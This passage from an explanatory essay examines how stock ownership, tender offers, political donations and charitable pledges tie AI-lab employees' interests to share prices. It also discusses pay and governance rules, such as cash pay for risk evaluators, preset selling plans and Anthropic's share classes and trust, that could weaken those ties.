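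The statement did not mention that Lehane had given advice when the super PAC was being set up. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group, had also told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that it was. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in his newsletter, Obsolete, that OpenAI's executives were distancing the company from the super PAC because some employees disliked the way it fought regulation. He thought some staff believed the executives but people in Washington did not.

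Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company. He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time", although Leading the Future had said they would give another $25 million in 2026. The New York Times revealed the change on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

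Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI caused the reversal. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits the staff. But according to Stan's summary of the Times report, Leading the Future said in February that it expected the second $25 million by the end of March. That date passed without the money arriving, at least a month before the tense meeting with Lehane, so Brockman may already have been hesitating.

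He also had his own concerns. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, according to Stan's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. In his Slack message, he wrote "I've been thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it", according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Yildirim also says that public opinion had turned sharply against AI, making any association with Leading the Future a liability. Staff objections probably contributed to his decision, but outsiders can't tell how much.

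The employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance are very unlikely to have changed Brockman's mind. Constantin reported the super PAC's launch on 19 June, eight days after the Slack message, and the press did not identify its OpenAI donors until July. If staff did change his mind, they did it by arguing with their leaders, which employees who had never sold shares could do just as well.

### Why Anthropic's donors are harder to interpret

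Anthropic's staff gave far more than OpenAI's, but their gifts are weaker evidence of independence because they matched company policy. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and later doubled it. Amodei gave his $1 million in May. An employee who supports the same group as the chief executive takes no risk at work and might impress a manager.

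These donors could also have a financial motive. If Anthropic already does much of what a new safety law would require, the law may cost its rivals more. During the primary campaign, one of Bores's opponents, Jack Schlossberg, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", Fortune (2026) reports. Bores replied that the contest was between ideologies, not companies. The gifts he received from OpenAI's staff support his view, because those donors were helping the side that supposedly served their employer's competitor.

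Donors at Anthropic may be sincere. The company recruits people who worry about AI, so its staff and leaders would often agree even if nobody owned any stock. Large donations to a cause that Anthropic opposed would be better evidence of the donors' independence.

The OpenAI employees who donated opposed one of their leaders, Brockman, under their own names in public records. Sneha Revanur, the founder of the AI-policy group Encode, told Fearn that the gifts suggested employees felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". However, they opposed his personal politics, not an official company position, and OpenAI had said they were free to donate.

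Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, gave Mission Local another reason for the employees' confidence. Their talent is hard to replace, which gives them power in the job market, and they presumably have job security. If that explains their confidence, they would feel free to oppose Brockman even without savings, though they would still need money to make a large donation.

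### Did share sales pay for the gifts?

Nobody has reported that any of these donors sold lab shares to fund a political donation. Federal filings list a donor's job and employer but not where the money came from.

According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, one person can give a candidate at most $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined. That is about 2% of a $320,000 salary, so most of the people who gave directly to Bores or Wiener could have donated without selling any stock.

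The largest gifts are much harder to pay for out of a salary. An engineer earning $405,000, the top of the range Anthropic advertised in August 2026, keeps about $243,000 after 40% tax. A $400,000 donation would take 20 months of that pay, and a $1 million donation more than four years. Donors on such salaries must have had other money. A tender offer is the most obvious source for people whose wealth is mostly private stock, but they could also have used bonuses, savings from an earlier job or family money.

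Being able to sell shares is not enough to make staff donate. Google DeepMind's staff can sell their vested shares without a tender offer, yet Mission Local found only about $320,000 in federal political gifts from them, $250,000 of it from one engineer to Public First. The comparison is rough, because many DeepMind staff work in London and US law bars most foreigners from donating.

Beliefs help explain the difference. Transformer points to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give their time and money where they will do the most good. Many of them went to work on AI because they thought it was important and dangerous. Transformer also mentions the labs' very high pay, much of which employees have pledged to donate. Staff at Transformer's own main donor, Coefficient Giving, gave to the same candidates, so Transformer is not a neutral observer of this network.

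An employee who thinks regulation would ruin the industry can just as easily give the proceeds of a share sale to Leading the Future. Before the midterms, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes Anthropic's donations in support of safety rules as well as donations meant to oppose such rules.

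Their wealth also gives the lab leaders with the largest stakes far more political influence than their staff. The $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave to Leading the Future was less than a thousandth of his $30 billion stake in OpenAI. An employee with $10 million of stock giving the same fraction would donate about $8,300. Tender offers let some employees respond with six-figure gifts, but the rising valuation that funds those gifts adds much more to the wealth of those leaders.

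### The charitable pledges

Lab employees and founders have promised much more to charity than they have given to politics. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Dario Amodei wrote in a January essay that leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", Fore reports.

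Anthropic itself intends to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts at up to three to one, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Shareholders bear some of the cost. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors included a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments.

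The value of the founders' pledge depends on the share price. In late October, it was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Less than a month later, the IPO had raised its value by about $32 billion, although the founders had not pledged a larger fraction of their stock. Anthropic describes the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

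It is unclear how much of this money will support AI safety. Pollard reports that the donors' priorities are still uncertain, and that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for a share.

### How a pledge can preserve the tie

The log utility used earlier assumes that an extra million matters less to someone who already has many. That makes sense for money people spend on themselves, but it may not hold for money they plan to give away. A malaria charity can spend its first million on bed nets for one district and its tenth on nets for another, where they may protect nearly as many people. If so, doubling the donation roughly doubles the good it does.

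Such a donor has little reason to diversify. The employee in the earlier example, whose $15 million of lab stock was equally likely to double or halve, would have accepted a guaranteed $15.1 million for it. A donor who cares only about the total amount given would accept no less than its average value of $18.75 million. If a tender offer let both sell at today's price, the donor should sell nothing, while the other employee should move nearly half of their wealth out of the lab.

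A pledge to donate can also give employees a moral reason to want a high share price. A 0.1% fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't change how its co-founders live, but the causes they have pledged to support would lose $112 million in total. An employee who would be ashamed to oppose a safety delay for personal gain might feel comfortable opposing it to protect donations for malaria nets.

Matching strengthens this effect. Suppose an employee plans to give $1 million of stock and the company adds three shares for every share donated, so the charity would receive $4 million. If the share price halves before the gift, the charity will receive $2 million less, compared with $500,000 less without the match.

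Donors also have a tax reason to hold on to their stock. In the United States, people who give shares to a nonprofit avoid the capital gains tax they would owe if they sold them. An employee who sells $1 million of shares and pays 40% tax has $600,000 left to donate, but could instead give the full $1 million in shares. Transformer notes that this advantage extends to nonprofit advocacy groups but not to political campaigns. Tender offers are therefore more useful to political donors than to charitable ones.

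The case against diversifying is weaker for people who want to fund AI safety, because the field is small and many of its donors own the same stock. Suppose safety groups receive $100 million a year from Anthropic's staff and $50 million from everyone else. If the share price and the staff's gifts both double, the groups' income rises to $250 million, and they may struggle to hire enough good people to use it. If both halve, their income falls to $100 million, and they may have to close good projects. Losing $50 million could do more harm than gaining $100 million does good, so these donors have a reason to sell some stock early even if they plan to give everything away.

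A donor who believes that a hasty release could kill many people would not accept it in order to give more. A pledge to donate is more likely to affect people's judgement when the risk seems small or uncertain, as it often will when a lab is deciding whether to run another month of tests.

### Stock that already belongs to a charity

Supporters of giving can reply that stock no longer makes employees richer once they have given it to a charity. For example, an employee might have $10 million of vested stock and want to give away $8 million of it. The table shows how much the employee and the charity would each lose if the share price halved, ignoring tax.

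| What has happened to the $8m | Employee's loss | Charity's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The employee has pledged it but could still keep it | $1m if they honour the pledge, $5m if they don't | $4m if they honour the pledge |
| The charity owns the shares | $1m | $4m |
| The charity has sold the shares | $1m | None |

An irrevocable gift cuts this employee's dollar exposure by 80%, much more than a capped tender offer usually would. A pledge alone does not guarantee any reduction. Even after a gift, an employee who cares about the charity has a reason to protect the share price until the charity sells the shares.

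According to Pollard, many of Anthropic's staff can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI's employees need the company's permission to transfer any shares, including to a charity.

Charities that own lab stock, or expect to receive some, also benefit from a high valuation. According to Pollard, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If 1% of that went to AI safety, that would be $370 million a year.

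This would create a conflict of interest for groups that test or criticise the labs. Suppose an evaluator gets 60% of its income from gifts of Anthropic stock and writes a report that would lower the share price by 10%. Publishing it would cut the evaluator's income by 6%, even if no donor took offence. Its income would also fall after a serious accident at the lab, when the public would most need independent scrutiny.

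Donations from individual employees probably compromise a watchdog group less than a grant from the lab would. Hundreds of donors are unlikely to withdraw their support at once, and many people who fund safety groups want them to be critical. A group that has already sold its donated shares no longer loses money when their price falls. Groups that hire staff because of pledges are most at risk, since donors can change their minds and the shares may lose much of their value before the group receives them.

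## Which pay and share-sale rules would loosen the tie further?

A tender offer weakens only one of an employee's three ties to a lab, the vested stock. Other rules could reduce the unvested stock or the employee's dependence on the lab for the next sale. The table compares five rules that a lab could adopt without a change in the law.

| Rule | Vested stock | Unvested stock | Access to the next sale |
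|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee former staff a place in sales | No change | No change | The lab can no longer exclude them |
| Vest stock faster | Grows | Shrinks | No change |
| Make staff hold vested stock for longer | Stays longer | No change | Comes later |
| Sell on a schedule fixed in advance | Shrinks steadily | No change | Still needed at a private lab |
| Pay in cash instead of stock | No new stock | No new stock | Not needed for new pay |

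### A guaranteed place in share sales

A private lab could write into its stock contracts that anyone with vested stock may join every tender offer on the same terms. OpenAI told former staff something similar in 2024, but a company can change a policy more easily than a contract. A contract would also give an excluded critic a simpler legal claim, because they would only have to prove that the lab left them out of a sale, not why.

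The contract should cover how sales are divided when current and former employees offer more stock than buyers want. Suppose current employees offer $1.5 billion, former employees offer $0.5 billion and buyers take $1.6 billion. If the lab cuts everyone's sales by the same proportion, each person sells 80% of what they offered. If current employees have priority, they sell everything they offered and former employees sell only 20%.

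Treating current and former employees equally costs the lab little, since buyers pay the same total either way. But the lab loses one way of keeping staff, because people who resign no longer get the lowest priority when selling shares.

Equal access doesn't help employees if the lab stops holding sales. To guard against this, the lab could promise to buy back up to $500,000 of stock from each person in any year without a tender offer. But it might struggle to raise the cash in a bad year, when shareholders would most want to sell.

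### Earning stock sooner and selling it later

Faster vesting reduces what employees lose if they resign or the lab dismisses them. For example, at a steady share price, an employee who gets a new $1 million grant every year, each vesting over four years, has an average of $2 million unvested after the first few years. If each grant vested over one year instead, the average would be $0.5 million.

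If each also has $3 million of other wealth, losing the job lowers log utility by ln(5/3) = 0.51 for the first employee and by ln(3.5/3) = 0.15 for the second. A rising share price widens the gap, because the older four-year grants have had more time to gain value.

OpenAI has made a smaller change. The Wall Street Journal reported that in December 2025 the company dropped a six-month vesting wait like the one Coxon faced at Anthropic, partly so that new staff would take risks without fearing dismissal before their first stock vested. This helps people in their first months, but an employee halfway through a four-year grant could still lose the unvested half.

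Faster vesting also lets people sell sooner, which can make them focus more on the short term, as it did for the chief executives Ladika and Sautner studied. A lab can avoid this by adding a holding period, during which owners may not sell their vested stock. For example, its leaders' stock could vest every month, with each portion held for another three years. They could then resign without losing their vested stock, but would still share the loss from any accident in those years.

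The holding period has to last as long as the risk of an accident does. In the earlier example, releasing a model early raised the share price by 5% but added a 10% chance of a 60% fall. Suppose the accident is equally likely to happen at any time in the two years after release. A leader who must hold $10 million of stock for one year, and then sells it, faces only half of that risk and gains $185,000 on average from the early release. If the leader must hold the stock for both years, they lose $130,000 on average.

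Holding periods suit leaders better than junior staff, because they delay the cash that would make a recent hire more independent. A lab could let everyone sell their first $1 million of stock as soon as it vests and apply the holding period only to the rest.

OpenAI's October 2025 sale, by contrast, set a high cap for longer-serving staff and didn't let the newest staff sell at all. The sale ended $3.7 billion below its permitted total, enough for 3,700 people to sell $1 million each. If buyers had wanted those shares, OpenAI could have let newer staff sell a little without lowering anyone else's limit.

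### Preset selling plans

Listed companies usually let staff trade only for a few weeks after each set of results. Insider-trading law also forbids employees to sell while they know something important that the public does not. A preset selling plan, called a 10b5-1 plan in the US after the SEC rule that governs it, lets them sell without breaking that law. The employee decides in advance how many shares to sell, when and at what price. A broker then carries out the plan, whatever the employee learns later.

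Companies mostly use these plans for executives, directors and some finance and legal staff. Even in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, only 13% of companies require or encourage directors and top executives to trade solely through such plans, according to a law firm's survey cited by 董 in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*.

In July 2026, Anthropic was discussing with outside advisers whether to make all its employees use them, and it is unclear whether the proposal went ahead. The Information first reported it in *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, explains that the company wanted staff to keep sharing information freely after the listing. Dario Amodei gives employees two long talks a month about his views. He said in 2023 that he closely guards the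 few things that need protection and keeps everything else as open as possible.

A preset plan matters for safety culture because it lets employees learn bad news without losing their next chance to sell. Under ordinary trading rules, an employee who hears about a serious undisclosed incident may have to stop selling until the public knows. Someone who needs cash for a house would then have a reason to avoid hearing about incidents, and managers would have a reason to tell fewer people.

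Spreading sales over the year also makes any single release date less important. Suppose an employee wants to sell 12,000 shares at about $83 each, and a delayed release lowers the price by 10% for one month. The delay costs the employee $99,600 if all the sales fall in that month, but only $8,300 if the plan sells 1,000 shares a month.

A scheduled-sale plan for all employees could also make selling less awkward. Where colleagues might see a sale as a sign of doubt about the company, they would learn little from one the employee had scheduled months earlier.

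The main drawback for employees is reduced flexibility. Liz Walsh, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, said staff can no longer trade when they wish once they have entered a share-sale plan. Someone who suddenly decided to resign in protest might be unable to bring a sale forward to pay their bills. Walsh also said more companies were considering such plans for all staff, especially start-ups with a lot of secret technology.

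If a plan sells shares only above a minimum price, the employee still has a strong reason to want the price above that level on the planned sale dates. A plan to sell a fixed number of shares at the market price avoids this. While OpenAI remains private, it could adapt the idea by asking staff to choose, a year ahead, what fraction of their stock they will sell in the next tender offer.

### Cash pay for risk evaluators

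Some lab employees test models for dangerous abilities or advise on whether a model is safe to release. If they own stock, a warning that stops a release could cost them a lot of money. Since 2024, people concerned about AI risk have debated whether labs should pay these employees entirely in cash.

Cash pay stops all three ties from growing. The evaluator's pay doesn't increase with the lab's valuation, includes no new stock to forfeit, and doesn't require a tender offer to turn it into money. Cash pay doesn't affect stock the evaluator already owns, so the lab would also have to buy that stock back or let them sell it.

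Cost was one of the first objections to replacing employees' stock with cash. A rough estimate from the 2024 debate put a mid-level engineer's or researcher's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in stock. Replacing that stock with cash for 1,000 such people would have cost nearly $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of a lab's staff evaluate risks, so making the change just for them would cost much less.

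The leading labs can now easily afford to replace evaluators' stock pay with cash. Paying 100 evaluators an extra $1.5 million each in cash, equal to OpenAI's average stock pay, would cost Anthropic $150 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Shareholders would recover part of the cost because the company would issue less new stock.

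Recruitment is a harder problem. A researcher who cares about both safety and money may prefer building models to evaluating them if only the building job comes with stock. No plausible cash bonus would have matched what Anthropic's stock gained in the year or so before its IPO. But a lab may want evaluators who do not mind missing such a gain.

Employees would also find it harder to change roles. The lab would have to define which jobs count as risk evaluation, and a researcher who moved into one would have to stop receiving stock. An evaluator who hoped to move back might avoid upsetting the managers of the team they wanted to join. A lab could reduce this problem by making evaluators wait a year or two before receiving stock in another role.

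Another objection is that if evaluators receive the same kind of pay as everyone else, their colleagues may see them as part of the group and respect a decision that costs everyone money. They may also take a warning more seriously when the person giving it will lose money too.

Supporters of cash pay reply that a lab should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that its response does not depend on how loyal an evaluator seems. A lab under commercial pressure may not keep to that plan, so evaluators' standing does matter. But a lab that relies on personal sacrifice will hear only from evaluators who are willing to make one. The person who raised this objection in the 2024 debate still concluded that labs should pay evaluators in cash.

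Other participants suggested bigger changes. One was to pay evaluators nothing until strong evidence proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. That would exclude good people without savings and might tempt others to take money from someone with an interest in the result. Another was "windfall equity" for a lab's wider staff, which would pay out only if AI safely brought the world enormous benefits. This would reward the right outcome, but somebody would have to decide whether it had happened, possibly decades later.

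No leading lab appears to have adopted cash-only pay for evaluators. Job adverts suggest that safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind received stock in 2024, like their colleagues. A lab could get a similar benefit by giving access to evaluators employed by another organisation. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators even if its rivals do not. If an outside group pays them, their salaries need not depend on Anthropic's share price, although the group may still receive donations of Anthropic stock.

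### Votes that carry no money

Anthropic's listing separated some voting rights from any financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of stock, three of which have no economic rights. Shares in those three classes give their owners no part of the profits and no gain when the company's value rises.

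Class E shares are for employees other than the co-founders. They carry votes "only on certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls these matters "specified protections".

One of them probably concerns Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the company's directors. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the listing did not let other shareholders do so.

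Class E shares are separate from ordinary stock, so an employee could sell every ordinary share and keep this vote. If each employee has an equal vote, a recent hire with no savings has as much say as an early engineer with $100 million. But the vote is narrow. Employees cannot use it in ordinary shareholder votes, and it gives them no direct say over when a model is released. If the vote ended when they left, anyone who resigned in protest would also lose it.

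Most employees with Class E votes also own ordinary stock, which could affect how they vote. If the trust's directors stopped a profitable model for safety reasons, employees with $232 billion at stake might side with the founders against the trust. OpenAI's staff helped defeat the company's board in 2023 without any formal vote. But if the founders need employees' support to overrule the trust, employees could also protect the trust by refusing. Those who had already sold much of their stock would have less to lose by refusing.

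Anthropic describes the trust's own members, by contrast, as "financially disinterested", so a delay that lowered the share price should not cost them money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors through a single Class T share. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the listing. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote.

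Having no financial stake does not make the trustees experts in AI risk. Lichtenberg lists the four as a health charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. Popular AI notes that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors, who depend on staff for information about its models. Evaluators who were paid in cash and reported directly to those directors could advise them without having stock to protect.

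Anthropic's co-founders control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and normally decides who fills the other three board seats. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary stock and still have a say in how the group uses that share. Founders often keep stock because they would lose control by selling it. Anthropic's founders no longer have that reason, but they have still kept nearly all of their stock.
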